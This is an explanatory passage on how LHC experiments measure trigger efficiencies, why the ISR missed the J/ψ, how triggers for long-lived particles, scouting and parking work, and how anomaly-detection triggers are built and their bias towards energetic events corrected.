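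Physicists deal with this by splitting the data. In the example, separate measurements for quiet and crowded crossings would give the correct values of 100% and 50%. CMS plots its muon efficiencies against momentum, direction and the number of collisions in the crossing. Splitting works for any shared cause that somebody has thought of and the detector recorded.

They also test the method on simulated collisions, where they know the true answer. *Track and Vertex Reconstruction with the ATLAS Inner Detector* (2026) does this for a related quantity, the efficiency of finding a muon's track, and reports that biases in tag-and-probe are the largest source of systematic uncertainty.

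Taus are harder, because they decay almost at once and the debris looks much like a narrow jet. ATLAS uses events in which one tau from a Z decays to an electron or muon, which serves as the tag, and the other decays to a narrow spray, which is the probe. It adds events with top quarks to reach higher momenta. Many of the probes are really jets, so ATLAS subtracts an estimate of them:

efficiency = (probes that pass − jets that pass) / (all probes − all jets)

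The correction can be large. If 400 of 1,000 probes were jets and the other 600 were real taus, and 60 jets and 540 taus passed, the uncorrected figure would be 60% and the corrected one 90%. The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on how well the jets are estimated.

Efficiencies in Run 3 differed a good deal between particles and detectors:

| Trigger | Measured efficiency |
|---|---|
| ATLAS muons above 25 GeV, central region, first stage, 2022 | about 60% |
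| ATLAS muons above 25 GeV, towards the ends of the detector, first stage, 2022 | about 80% |
| CMS single muons | above 90% |
| ATLAS single taus, well above threshold, 2022–2023 | 90–98% |
| CMS taus, 20 GeV above threshold, first stage | typically above 90% |

The ATLAS software stage kept nearly all the muons that reached it, so almost all the losses came from the first stage. The ATLAS tau figures are from *Performance of the ATLAS tau trigger in Run 3 and future prospects*, and both CMS figures are from *High-level hadronic tau lepton triggers of the CMS experiment in proton-proton collisions* (2026).

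Measurements like these reveal faults that simulation misses. In 2017, CMS introduced a new muon algorithm that had passed its tests on simulated events. In real collisions it did worse than the one it replaced, because of weaknesses the tests had not exposed, and CMS patched the new algorithm over the following months.

But muons from Z bosons are fairly easy to trigger on, because they usually have little activity around them, as the standard single-muon triggers require. A muon inside a jet could fail the same trigger nearly every time without changing the efficiency measured on Z bosons. CMS also uses the J/ψ, a much lighter particle, to test muons at low momentum (*Physics Objects in CMS Run 3*, 2026). This extends the range of momenta but does not cover every setting in which a muon can appear.

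The fraction of particles a trigger keeps can depend on what else is in the event, even for particles of the same type. In ATLAS simulations, a track-counting step of the tau trigger kept 98% of taus from Z bosons but 93% of taus in events with top quarks, which contain more particles. The difference can be much larger for long-lived particles, which travel some way before decaying. The standard algorithms are usually inadequate for these particles, according to *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026).

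### Events that another trigger kept

Jets and missing momentum have no equally convenient pair, so physicists measure them on events stored for an unrelated reason. CMS tests its jet triggers on events that a lepton trigger selected, meaning one that looks for an electron or muon. The efficiency of trigger A is the fraction of trigger B's events that A would also have kept:

efficiency of A = events that pass both A and B / events that pass B

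ATLAS uses muons to test its trigger for missing transverse momentum, the imbalance left when particles such as neutrinos escape undetected. The trigger's algorithms exclude muons, so when a Z boson moving sideways to the beam decays into two muons, they calculate an imbalance about equal to the Z's sideways momentum. The muon trigger stores the event. Physicists then use the muons to work out how large the imbalance should be and check whether the missing-momentum trigger would have fired.

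CMS needed this approach for its single-tau trigger, which has a threshold of 180 GeV. Too few Z bosons produce taus that energetic for tag-and-probe to work, so CMS selected events with large missing momentum, which include W bosons decaying to a tau and a neutrino.

Physicists assume that passing B makes an event neither more nor less likely to pass A. This can fail even when the two triggers select for different things. Suppose A keeps half of all events of some kind, but B keeps only the energetic ones, of which A keeps 70%. A's efficiency measured on B's events would then be 70% instead of 50%. Physicists can reduce the error by comparing events of equal energy, but here too they have to know what the triggers have in common.

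### The turn-on curve

A trigger with a threshold of 100 GeV does not keep everything above 100 GeV and drop everything below. It works from coarse, hurried measurements, which cost it accuracy, as *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) explains, while analysts later use a more careful reconstruction of the same event. Plotted against the careful value, the efficiency climbs gradually from zero to a plateau. This is the turn-on curve. In an idealised case it is

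ε(E) = plateau × Φ((E − T) / σ)

where E is the energy from the careful reconstruction, T is the threshold, σ is the typical error of the trigger's measurement and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a threshold of 100 GeV, an error of 10 GeV and a plateau of 100%, the trigger keeps 16% of objects at 90 GeV, 50% at 100 GeV, 84% at 110 GeV and 99.9% at 130 GeV.

A trigger's nominal threshold can also be far from its real one. An ATLAS first-stage trigger for jets above 100 GeV reached 50% efficiency only at about 160 GeV, because the first stage did not apply the energy corrections that the later reconstruction used.

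Analysts usually avoid the slope and use only data from the plateau, where a small error in their understanding of the trigger has little effect on the result. If the threshold in the example drifted up by 1 GeV, the efficiency would fall from 50% to 46% at 100 GeV but would hardly change at 130 GeV.

*Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes a search that followed this rule. CMS looked for a heavy unknown particle that would show up as two jets, and required the combined mass of the jets to be above 1,455 GeV so that the triggers were fully efficient. The cut discards stored events below that mass, possibly including good ones, so the search cannot test for a particle of 1,000 GeV. But CMS could interpret the absence of a signal above 1,455 GeV without correcting for events the triggers missed.

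A trigger's efficiency can level off as one quantity increases while the trigger still loses events because of another. The efficiency of the central ATLAS muon trigger levels off near 60%, however energetic the muon is. A first-stage ATLAS trigger for four jets became less efficient at high momentum, because nearby jets merged and the electronics counted too few.

These curves all leave out a further loss. Physicists calculate trigger efficiencies relative to the particles that the careful reconstruction found. If the reconstruction also misses a particle, that particle is in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so analysts have to measure this loss separately.

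### Particles that exist only in simulation

To set a limit on a particle that nobody has seen, physicists need to know the trigger's efficiency, which is the fraction of those particles it would have kept. They simulate the particle and its passage through the detector, apply the trigger to the result, and multiply the simulated efficiency by a scale factor that corrects for known faults in the simulation. The scale factor is the efficiency measured in real data divided by the efficiency in simulation for the same known process. If the trigger keeps 80% of the simulated particles and the scale factor is 0.95, the corrected efficiency is 76%.

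The scale factors for ATLAS taus range from 0.95 to 1.05, with an uncertainty of 2–3%. These corrections are small, but they come from known particles, and physicists have to assume that they hold for a new one. CMS tested its tau triggers on a simulated particle with a mass of 4,000 GeV that decays into two taus, giving each up to about 2,000 GeV. The ATLAS tag-and-probe measurement in 2022 had enough events only up to about 200 GeV. Above 440 GeV, ATLAS drops both the tau identification and the track count. Candidates that energetic are rare enough that keeping them all takes few resources.

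CMS could simulate its 4,000 GeV particle because theorists had specified how it would decay. To calculate any efficiency, a physicist has to specify which events to count, such as muons from Z bosons or the decays of a hypothetical particle. These methods therefore can't measure the loss of a signal that nobody has thought of, because there is no decay to simulate and no known particle to use as a probe. A zero-bias sample might contain an example, but only if the signal is common enough to turn up among 10 crossings a second, and somebody would still have to notice it.

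## Signals that triggers were not built to see

Physicists sometimes learn what an experiment missed when another laboratory finds it. In November 1974, two American laboratories, Brookhaven and SLAC, announced that they had discovered the same particle, the J/ψ. It consists of a charm quark and its antiquark and has about three times the mass of a proton. The discovery convinced most of the remaining doubters that quarks were real. CERN missed it, although its Intersecting Storage Rings (ISR), the first proton-proton collider, had been running since 1971. Tannenbaum (2018), in *How hadron collider experiments contributed to the development of QCD*, puts the production rate per collision at the ISR at about a hundred times the rate in the Brookhaven experiment, which ran at much lower energy.

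### The J/ψ and the pions

Physicists at the ISR expected to see very little at right angles to the beams. Cosmic-ray data suggested that the yield of pions, light particles that collisions produce in abundance, falls with transverse momentum pT as

yield ∝ exp(−6 pT)

with pT in GeV. By this formula, the yield at 3 GeV would be about 66 million times lower than the yield near zero. Di Lella (2014), in *Experiments at CERN in the Decade 1964*, sums up the prevailing opinion as "Nothing happens at 90°".

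A team from CERN, Columbia and Rockefeller designed the R103 experiment on this assumption. It had two large arrays of lead glass on opposite sides of the collision point, to catch an electron and a positron flying apart. The preliminary design included gas Cherenkov counters, which distinguish electrons from pions. The team expected only low-momentum pions at that angle, so it left the counters out of the final version. It also made the arrays cover more of the space around the collision point.

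The team also had a clue. In 1968, Leon Lederman's group at Brookhaven had measured pairs of muons and found a shoulder in the distribution of their masses, near 3.5 GeV. The apparatus could measure a mass only to within about 15%, which smeared the J/ψ's sharp peak into a shoulder that nobody could interpret. In *The Discovery of the Upsilon, Bottom Quark, and B Mesons*, Lederman recalls that he went to CERN specifically to find out what the shoulder was.

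R103 instead found pions at high transverse momentum, up to about ten million times more than the formula predicted. This was a major discovery because it showed that the constituents of protons scatter off one another through the strong force. But a neutral pion decays into photons, which lead glass registers much as it does electrons, so pairs of pions on opposite sides kept setting off the trigger. The spark chambers could record only about ten events a second, and Di Lella, who worked on R103, writes that the team could control the rate only by raising the trigger's energy threshold. Albrow (2011), in *Physics in collision*, gives the new threshold as 1.5 GeV, "just too high" to accept the J/ψ.

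A J/ψ at rest gives its electron and positron 1.55 GeV each, which should put both just above the threshold. If the J/ψ is moving, however, one often gets less energy than the other and may fall below it. A slightly low measurement in the lead glass can have the same effect.

Both accounts date from about forty years after the event, and only Albrow gives a number. Lederman doesn't mention a threshold, but writes that the team had no data on pairs below 4 GeV because a strange background swamped them and because radiation was turning the lead glass yellow, which nobody had noticed yet. Darriulat (2012), in *Large-transverse-momentum processes*, also doesn't mention a threshold, but agrees that the pions made searches for new particles much harder than physicists had hoped. These accounts are consistent, since raising the threshold was a response to the background. Yellowed glass also passes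 less light, so it would have pushed the real threshold above the nominal one. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the pion background led R103 to raise its threshold and that this put the J/ψ largely or wholly out of reach.

It is less clear that the threshold was the reason CERN missed the discovery. Albrow sees "no single answer" to how the ISR missed the particle. Another experiment there was looking for single muons and had a detector on only one side, so it had little chance of catching both muons from a J/ψ. Its team gave up partly because pions decaying to muons produced more background than expected. Few if any theorists at the time would have pressed for a search for narrow peaks in electron or muon pairs.

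The R103 team also had a second chance when it joined physicists from Saclay in a new experiment, R105, which had Cherenkov counters and could trigger on electrons down to 1 GeV. By July 1974 they had found single electrons at a rate of about one for every 10,000 pions. Something had to balance each electron's momentum, so they spent the next few months looking for a partner in the opposite arm of the detector, but found nothing. The J/ψ was announced on November 11, the day workers began removing R105 from the collider.

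Within two weeks the team found a bug in its software. The program for one arm should have rejected tracks that passed near the gaps between certain counters, but it rejected tracks across the whole bank. After fixing the bug, the team found seven electron–positron pairs, four of them close to 3 GeV. Di Lella, Pope and colleagues eventually published 11 pairs above 2.5 GeV and attributed nine to the new particle.

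R105 could recover these events because they were already on tape when the software rejected them, but nobody could recover an event that R103's trigger had not recorded. Stored data also helped at SLAC. In Physics Today's *Recollections of the November Revolution*, Roy Schwitters describes rechecking earlier measurements in the summer of 1974 and finding two runs whose results were five and seven times too high. The team later returned to that energy and found the particle.

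### Particles that decay in the wrong place

Pions obscured the J/ψ because the trigger couldn't distinguish them from electrons. An LHC trigger can also lose an event that resembles no known process if the trigger has no time to examine the unusual part.

Strassler (2014), in *Trigger Failure, and Repair, at the LHC*, imagines that one Higgs boson in a hundred decays into two particles of an unknown kind, X, each of which travels about a metre before it turns into a quark and an antiquark. Each X then produces a spray of particles that starts inside the detector, far from the collision. A physicist who saw this in full detail would be excited, because no known particles decay in this way. But the first stage of the trigger gets no tracking data, so it registers three low-energy jets, one from an ordinary gluon and two from the X particles. A standard trigger would discard the event, because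 the LHC produces enormous numbers of events with jets like these every second.

In 2006, before the LHC started up, Strassler and Kathryn Zurek, then a student, studied theories that predict phenomena that would rarely set off the usual triggers. Strassler says the work played a minor role in encouraging ATLAS and CMS to add new conditions to their trigger menus. The experiments later used some of the techniques the two had suggested.

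One way to save the event was to reuse a condition written for taus, which lets narrow jets pass the first stage at lower energies than wide ones. Strassler's illustrative thresholds are 50 GeV for a narrow jet and 100 GeV for an ordinary one. An X that decays inside the calorimeter, the part of the detector that measures energy, also makes a narrow jet, because its debris has little room to spread out. The event then passes the first stage as a suspected tau.

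The software stage has tracking data, but only enough time to search for tracks that start near the collision point. It can still detect that two of the three jets have no tracks. It can also detect a jet that left energy in the outer layer of the calorimeter and almost none in the inner layer, as happens when a particle decays between the two. Either pattern is a reason to store the event.

These conditions also let in many unwanted events. Electronic noise can imitate a jet, a failure in part of the tracker can erase tracks, and a stray proton can hit the accelerator and send a muon into the calorimeter from outside. An ordinary jet also occasionally contains only neutral particles. Physicists have to sort through these events by hand or with slower software.

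ATLAS began developing this strategy in 2006 and used it to search the data from 2011 and 2012 for events in which both X particles decayed in the outer calorimeter. It found none above background. For an X with a mass of 25 GeV that travels about a metre, ATLAS concluded that at most 2.5% of Higgs bosons decay this way. ATLAS had produced about 500,000 Higgs bosons, so up to 12,500 of them could still have done so. Strassler estimated that even the least suitable triggers would have stored at least 1% of the X particles. If there were 10,000 X particles, about a hundred would be scattered among billions of events stored for other reasons.

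CMS now has a large set of triggers designed for long-lived particles. *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* explains that most trigger software is written for particles that decay immediately, largely to save time. The software has to join hits in the tracker into curves, and the number of possible combinations is very large unless every track has to start near the beam.

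The CMS triggers therefore use several kinds of evidence. Some select jets or muons whose paths don't trace back to the collision. Others select tracks that stop partway through the tracker, which can happen when a charged particle decays into an invisible particle and one too slow to track. Others select showers of particles in the muon chambers, which ordinary jets seldom reach. CMS also runs triggers when no bunches are crossing, to detect particles that stopped in the detector and decayed later.

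Arrival time is another clue. Light takes 3.3 nanoseconds to travel a metre, and a heavy particle moving at half that speed takes 6.7. The central part of the CMS electromagnetic calorimeter measures arrival times to better than 0.2 nanoseconds for energies above 10 GeV, so it could easily detect the particle's 3.3-nanosecond delay.

None of this helps if the first stage has already discarded the event. For Run 3, CMS therefore added first-stage conditions for displaced muons, showers in the muon chambers, and displaced or late jets. It also raised the first stage's output rate, partly to accommodate triggers like these. LHCb, a smaller LHC experiment, runs its trigger entirely in software and can use displaced tracks from the start.

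CMS tests these triggers on simulated particles from several theoretical models, so the triggers could select a much smaller fraction of long-lived particles that decay in some other way, or none of them.

### Scouting and parking

Adding a condition to the trigger menu helps with one kind of signal at a time. In 2011, CMS also began using two methods, scouting and parking, to keep more events of many kinds. Both relax the original trigger's assumption that an event must be either stored in full and processed promptly or discarded.

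Reconstructing an event in full takes a lot of computer time, and CMS normally does it soon after recording. With parking, CMS stores the complete detector data for some events but waits months or longer to reconstruct them. This lets it store more events than its computers could process at the time. Physicists lose no detail, but they have to wait for results, and each event still takes up about a megabyte.

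Scouting reduces the data stored for each event. The software stage has to work out roughly which particles an event contains before it can make a decision. CMS stores this summary, a few kilobytes per event, and discards the detector data behind it.

In *Innovations in Data Collection at the LHC*, Strassler (2024) recounts that critics of scouting argued the trigger's measurements were too crude for research. They said errors might hide a new phenomenon or, worse, create something that looked like one. Both the potential gain from scouting and the danger of such errors grow with the number of events.

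Suppose that CMS can keep either one in every 100 events in full or all of them as summaries. Keeping all of them multiplies a signal by 100 but the random fluctuations in the background by only 10. An unnoticeable excess of half a standard deviation then grows to five standard deviations, the usual requirement for a discovery. This assumes that the summaries are as accurate as the full events. If the trigger's measurements inflate one part of the background by 0.1%, collecting more data won't average that out. Among a million background events, the false excess would equal one standard deviation. Among 100 million, it would equal ten and could be mistaken for a new particle.

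The critics were too pessimistic. CMS physicists used the summaries for research, so the experiment expanded scouting for the run that began in 2015 and again for Run 3. ATLAS developed a similar programme. Some of CMS's triggers for long-lived particles use scouting to look for pairs of muons.

The loss of the detector data is still permanent. R105's physicists could correct their bug because they had the original measurements. If CMS finds a mistake in how the trigger reconstructed a jet, it can adjust the stored energies but can't reconstruct the jet again. Physicists also can't search a summary for a displaced track that the trigger never tried to find.

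Scouting and parking at the software stage can't recover crossings that the first stage rejects. In 2023, CMS began storing some of the first stage's own information about these crossings, but it is much cruder and for now includes nothing from the tracker. An upgrade planned for around the end of the decade will give the first stage some tracking data.

| Stream at CMS | What CMS stores | What it gives up |
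|---|---|---|
| Standard | Full detector data, for prompt reconstruction | Most events |
| Parking | Full detector data, for later reconstruction | Early results |
| Scouting | Particles and jets as the software stage measured them | Detector data, and any second reconstruction |
| First-stage scouting | Coarse objects from the first stage | Detector data and, for now, all tracks |

Parked data can be especially useful for studying unexpected decays. In 2012, one of the parking triggers at CMS selected events with two energetic jets of the kind that often accompany a Higgs boson produced when two quarks scatter. The selection depended little on how the Higgs boson decayed. The jets get the event stored, like the tag in tag-and-probe, so physicists can examine any decay of the Higgs boson, including those that a trigger for particular decay products would miss.

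Stored events can go unstudied. At the end of 2014, Strassler wrote that the parked data from 2012 were mostly unexplored, and hoped they wouldn't sit unused until after 2018. When a reader asked about progress, he replied that most people were busy preparing for the next run.

### Whether the LHC has missed something

Physicists disagree about how much these losses matter. Michael Tuts, a physicist on ATLAS, argues in Nautilus' *Discovering the Expected* (2013) that the trigger's definition of "interesting" is based on existing theory, and that the trigger could throw out a new kind of decay that looks too weird or deceptively ordinary. His extreme example of the weird kind is a collision whose energy vanishes. The trigger would have nothing to fire on, and the only sign would be a lower collision count than expected, which would be very hard to establish. A trigger that learns to recognise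 unusual events might catch some weird decays, but it would miss those that look ordinary.

Andreas Hoecker, also of ATLAS, thinks the discarded collisions are unlikely to contain important new physics. He told ScienceAlert that the interesting processes physicists know of are rare, occurring at most a few hundred times a second, and that the triggers pick these out. The triggers mainly discard soft collisions, which produce particles of low momentum. He asked why earlier, less energetic colliders had not discovered new light particles if soft collisions produce them.

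Hoecker's argument is good for light particles that collisions produce directly and often, because physicists had decades to find them with machines and detectors that had different weaknesses. The J/ψ supports his argument. The ISR missed it, but this did physics very little harm once two American laboratories had found the particle.

The argument is weaker for light particles that come mainly from the decay of heavy ones. Strassler points out that in many theories the Higgs boson is the most common source of new light particles and the easiest place to discover them. Earlier colliders made few Higgs bosons or none, so their failure to find such particles is weak evidence against them. The X particles in his example have masses of 10 to 40 GeV, well within the energy range of older machines, yet the ATLAS search did not rule out thousands of them. No other collider reaches the LHC's energy,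 so no other laboratory can find what ATLAS and CMS discard, as Brookhaven and SLAC found what the ISR had missed.

Hoecker accepts that the trigger inevitably throws away some good physics, and that ATLAS could well have missed a dark photon, a hypothetical light particle that interacts very weakly with ordinary matter. He would rather build better detectors and triggers than store everything, which would mostly waste computing power. He and Strassler disagree mainly about how much good physics the discarded events might contain, and the stored data can't settle that.

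Philosophers of science have also studied this question. Slobodan Perovic, in *Missing experimental challenges to the Standard Model of particle physics* (2011), argues that highly automated selection is much better at confirming specific hypotheses than at broad exploration, which makes it more likely to miss anomalies. Koray Karaca, in *A case study in experimental exploration* (2017), uses data selection at ATLAS to argue that an experiment can depend on theory and still explore, provided that its procedures are designed to widen the range of possible results. The triggers for long-lived particles are a fair example of how physicists can meet this condition. Perovic would rather spend more on colliders that need less filtering, particularly electron-positron colliders like the one SLAC used to find the J/ψ.

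## Triggers that select whatever looks unusual

Most conditions on a trigger menu describe an expected signal. *Hunting anomalies with an AI trigger* (Ngadiuba and Pierini, 2021) proposed adding a neural network to the first stage of the trigger that instead keeps unusual events. The network would be trained on ordinary collisions and would select the events that least resemble them. Physicists could then study an "anomaly catalogue" of these events for ideas for new theories. CMS began running two triggers of this kind in 2024, AXOL1TL and CICADA.

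### How the two triggers score an event

Both triggers are based on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. CMS trained the autoencoders on zero-bias data, the crossings it records whatever they contain, so the training examples reflected no theory of new physics. A few numbers can't describe every possible event in full. The network gets good at the common kinds and tends to reconstruct rare ones badly. The size of the error can therefore serve as an anomaly score:

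score = (x₁ − x′₁)² + (x₂ − x′₂)² + …

Each x is an input and x′ is its reconstruction. A trigger like this selects inputs by their reconstruction error. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that auditors use on language models also produce this error, but auditors mostly read their features.

AXOL1TL has to produce its score within 50 nanoseconds. According to Fast Machine Learning Foundation's *Anomaly Detection for New Physics at CMS Level 1 Trigger*, the developers met this limit by cutting off the half of the network that does the reconstruction. The remaining half, the encoder, describes each event by eight bell curves, and training penalises curves whose means are far from zero. Ordinary events mostly end up with means near zero. Gandrakota (2024), in *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment*, gives the substitute score as the sum of the squared means:

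score = μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₈²

CMS also had to shrink CICADA. It first trained a full autoencoder, then trained a much smaller network to predict the autoencoder's error directly from the event. The smaller network runs in about 80 nanoseconds.

AXOL1TL's inputs are the momenta and directions of up to ten jets, four muons and four electrons or photons, plus the missing transverse momentum. CICADA uses an 18-by-14 grid of calorimeter energies, which is earlier and cruder data because no electronics have yet grouped the energies into jets. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics* (Gonski, Ott and colleagues, 2026) describes AXOL1TL as particularly sensitive to well-clustered decay products like those of known particles, and CICADA as better at finding large numbers of low-energy particles that never form a proper jet.

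The triggers can detect that an event is unusual only if it shows in these inputs. Strassler's hypothetical X particles stand out by their tracks, which neither trigger can use, so an event containing them would probably get an ordinary score.

### Four billion events

The two triggers selected more than four billion events in 2024. Nearly all came from AXOL1TL, because CICADA recorded data for only 1–2% as many collisions as AXOL1TL did. Almost 740 million events were unique, meaning that no other first-stage algorithm selected them, so CMS would otherwise have lost them for good. Vami reports that these unique events took up less than 1% of the first stage's output rate.

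CMS ran AXOL1TL with several thresholds at once. CMS gives these totals for 2024, from which the last column follows:

| AXOL1TL threshold | Events selected | Unique events | Unique share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4.22 billion | 738 million | 17.5% |
| Tight | 2.62 billion | 318 million | 12.2% |
| Very tight | 0.95 billion | 48 million | 5.0% |

The share of events that only AXOL1TL selects falls as its threshold rises. The ordinary triggers had also selected 95% of the events it scored as most unusual. *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) acknowledges a bias towards events with many particles, high total momentum or large missing momentum, which the ordinary triggers typically collect already.

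This matters more because of how CMS stored the events. In the arrangement Gandrakota describes, CMS sent events above the medium threshold to scouting and fully reconstructed those above the very tight one. If CMS stored these events that way, about 690 million of the 738 million unique events exist only as scouting summaries.

CMS also points out that the unique events lie below the thresholds of its ordinary triggers. That is partly true by definition, since an event above one of those thresholds would not have been unique. Simulated signals are a better guide to what the new triggers add. Gandrakota reports an estimated 46% gain in efficiency over the rest of the first stage for an exotic decay of the Higgs boson to four bottom quarks, when AXOL1TL passes 1,000 events a second.

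Ordinary events can also start to score as unusual if the number of collisions per crossing changes or the detector's response drifts. CMS therefore has to monitor the triggers and retrain them from time to time, and it uses thresholds to control their rates.

In 2025, CMS replaced AXOL1TL with a fifth version, which condenses each event into a smaller set of learned features, runs a complete autoencoder on those features, and uses the reconstruction error as the score. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that the new version was more efficient than its predecessor for most of the simulated signals at the same total rate. It also outperformed an ordinary trigger based on total jet momentum while selecting fewer events.

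ATLAS has its own anomaly trigger, GELATO, with an autoencoder at each of the trigger's two stages. The second examines only events that the first has passed. ATLAS trained both on its enhanced-bias sample. Gonski and colleagues report that, in simulation, GELATO raised the efficiency for various hypothetical signals by 5–70% at the first stage and 3–30% at the second. ATLAS has been much more cautious than CMS about using its anomaly trigger. Giacalone's review for a May 2026 conference, a month before Run 3 ended, gives rates of one event a second at the first stage, against a target of 500, and one every ten seconds at the second.

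### Peaks at the J/ψ and the Z

To check what AXOL1TL was selecting, CMS plotted the masses of the muon pairs in the selected events. The plot had clear peaks at the masses of the J/ψ and the Z boson, and the Z peak was stronger relative to the rest of the plot than in zero-bias data. CMS had not trained the network to look for either particle or for any particular mass.

Vami takes the clean Z peak as a sign that the trigger "concentrates on exactly the events a physicist would consider interesting". The peak does rule out some failures, since a trigger that fired mainly on electronic noise would hardly produce one. But CMS built AXOL1TL to find events that physicists would not have thought to look for, and CMS already had good triggers for Z bosons. The peak may therefore mean that the network has learned to select the kinds of events that the trigger menu already selects.

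J/ψ particles and Z bosons will show up in any large enough sample of muon pairs, so the peaks alone aren't conclusive. The stronger Z peak is more informative, but a trigger that just added up momentum would enhance the Z in the same way. A Z boson is about thirty times as heavy as a J/ψ, so when it decays at rest each muon gets about 45 GeV instead of about 1.5 GeV.

The plot therefore shows that AXOL1TL selects real particles, but not whether it responds to anything more unusual than high energy. The small unique share at the very tight threshold suggests that much of the score measures energy and particle count. A rare process that produces only low-momentum particles would be a harder test.

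### Why unusual mostly means energetic

Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis (2025), in *DECADE*, trace this preference to the training data. Collisions become much rarer as the momentum and number of particles increase, so the training data contain few energetic events. The network therefore reconstructs these events poorly and gives them high scores. The paper points to the same pattern in AXOL1TL and GELATO, which generally become more efficient as the mass scale of the signal rises.

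Their correction leaves the network alone and changes the threshold. Let x stand for the variables that ordinary triggers use, such as the momentum of the most energetic jet, and let y be the anomaly score. A normal anomaly trigger keeps every event with y above one fixed number. The correction replaces that number with a threshold Y(x) that depends on x, chosen so that the same fraction q of background events passes everywhere:

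P(y > Y(x) | x) = q for every x

If R(x) background events a second occur at some value of x, then q × R(x) of them pass. Adding these up over all values of x gives q times the total collision rate, so physicists can choose q to fit the rate they have available. The rule is equivalent to calculating a corrected score

y′ = y − Y(x)

and keeping the event if y′ is above zero. Events with the same x all have the same number subtracted, so their ranking relative to one another doesn't change.

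An invented example shows how much this can alter the selection. Suppose there are a million ordinary events with a leading jet of 20 GeV and 10,000 with a leading jet of 80 GeV. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 2 in the low-energy group and 5 in the high-energy group.

| Leading jet | Ordinary events | Average score | Kept with a fixed threshold of 6 | Kept with q = 0.16% |
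|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GeV | 1,000,000 | 2 | 32 | 1,600 |
| 80 GeV | 10,000 | 5 | 1,587 | 16 |

The total is almost the same, but with the fixed threshold 98% of it goes to energetic events. The correction sets the threshold at about 4.9 for low-energy events and 7.9 for energetic ones. A low-energy event scoring 5.5 now passes because it is very unusual for its energy, while an energetic event scoring 6.5 no longer does.

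In practice nobody knows Y(x) exactly, so Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis estimate it by quantile regression. They fit a function of x that minimises the pinball loss, which charges a different price for events on each side of a proposed threshold t:

loss = (1 − q) × (y − t) if y is above t

loss = q × (t − y) if y is below t

Raising t slightly reduces the loss at a rate of 1 − q for each event above it and increases the loss at a rate of q for each event below. If P is the fraction above, the two effects balance when (1 − q)P = q(1 − P), which gives P = q, so the loss is lowest at the threshold they want. Their fitted function is a small set of decision trees, which they estimate would take 8 nanoseconds on a trigger chip and could run while the autoencoder calculates the score.

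### What the correction gained in simulation

Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis tested the method on simulated collisions with a simplified menu of two ordinary triggers, one for jets above 100 GeV and one for photons above 30 GeV. They then added an anomaly trigger, with and without the correction, and in both cases set its threshold to select 1,350 unique events a second.

| Anomaly trigger | Total selected per second | Unique per second | Unique share |
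|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1,620 | 1,350 | 83% |
| Corrected | 1,420 | 1,350 | 95% |

The rise from 83% to 95% comes from less overlap with the ordinary triggers, since the number of unique events was the same by design. Less overlap frees very little capacity, because the ordinary triggers would have kept the overlapping events anyway. The more important change is that the trigger selects different unique events.

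To see this, they used pairs of photons produced by known processes. A light unknown particle could decay into such a pair, but its photons would often have too little energy to pass an ordinary trigger. A 40 GeV particle decaying at rest gives each photon 20 GeV, well below the simulation's 30 GeV threshold. R103 probably missed the J/ψ because of a similar problem.

The corrected trigger caught a much larger share of photon pairs with low mass and low momentum, including in some regions where the ordinary triggers caught few or none. The gain was largest for pairs with no accompanying jet. For pairs with at least two jets, the correction raised efficiency when the total momentum was below 100 GeV and slightly lowered it above that. Even there, the full trigger menu caught more pairs than it would have without an anomaly trigger.

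The simulation gave the triggers cleaner measurements than real trigger electronics produce, so these gains demonstrate the principle but don't predict what ATLAS or CMS would achieve. The correction also evens out selection only across the variables in x and those correlated with them. If the score depends on something else, such as the direction of the jets, that bias can remain. A constant q guarantees a share of the background at every energy, but not a share of every signal. A low-energy signal that looks typical of low-energy events will still score below Y(x), and its efficiency can still be zero.

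The method needs only a score and a variable that the score follows too closely, so an audit of a language model could also use it, with transcript length as the variable.

### Looking for anomalies in stored data

CMS had already used this kind of threshold in the search Vami describes, which looked for a heavy particle decaying to two jets. That search used stored events, so physicists had time to try several methods and retrain them. *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) reports the results.

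CMS assumed that the heavy particle decays into two lighter ones, each of which produces a single wide jet with an unusual internal structure, such as several separate prongs. It selected events with unusual jets and looked for a bump in the distribution of the pair's total mass. An autoencoder gives heavy pairs high anomaly scores just because they are rare, and favoring them would have distorted that distribution. For its autoencoder method, CMS therefore kept the most anomalous 10% of events at each mass.

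That was one of five methods:

| Method | How it selects events |
|---|---|
| VAE-QR | An autoencoder trained on ordinary jets reconstructs both jets badly |
| CWoLa Hunting | A classifier learns to tell events in one range of masses from events in the neighbouring ranges |
| TNT | Like CWoLa Hunting, but an autoencoder's score for one jet helps to choose training examples for the other |
| CATHODE | A classifier learns to tell real events in the range from synthetic background events |
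| QUAK | A model compares each event with simulated background and a variety of simulated signals |

CWoLa Hunting, TNT and CATHODE need no labelled examples of a signal. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) explains why this can work. Suppose that a fraction f of the events in a mass range are signal. For jets with any given properties, the ratio of their density in the data to their density in pure background is

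data / background = (1 − f) + f × (signal / background)

The ratio of data to background rises whenever the ratio of signal to background rises. A classifier that learns to tell the data from background therefore also learns to rank events by how much they resemble the signal, even though nobody has specified the signal. If f is zero, the ratio of data to background is 1 everywhere and the classifier learns only random fluctuations.

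A faint signal is hard to learn from. If only 0.1% of jets are signal, a kind of jet that is 100 times as common in the signal as in the background is only about 1.1 times as common in the data as in pure background. The efficiency of these methods therefore depends on how much signal the data contain, so physicists can't measure it once and divide by it, as they would for a muon trigger.

To deal with this, CMS built a simulated data set about a fifth the size of the real one, added different amounts of simulated signal, and repeated the whole search, including the training, for each amount. For signals with two prongs in each jet and signals with three, every method was more sensitive than an inclusive search, which uses all the events without looking inside the jets. No method was best for both. A version of QUAK that CMS had trained on the exact signal it was looking for did better than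 all of them.

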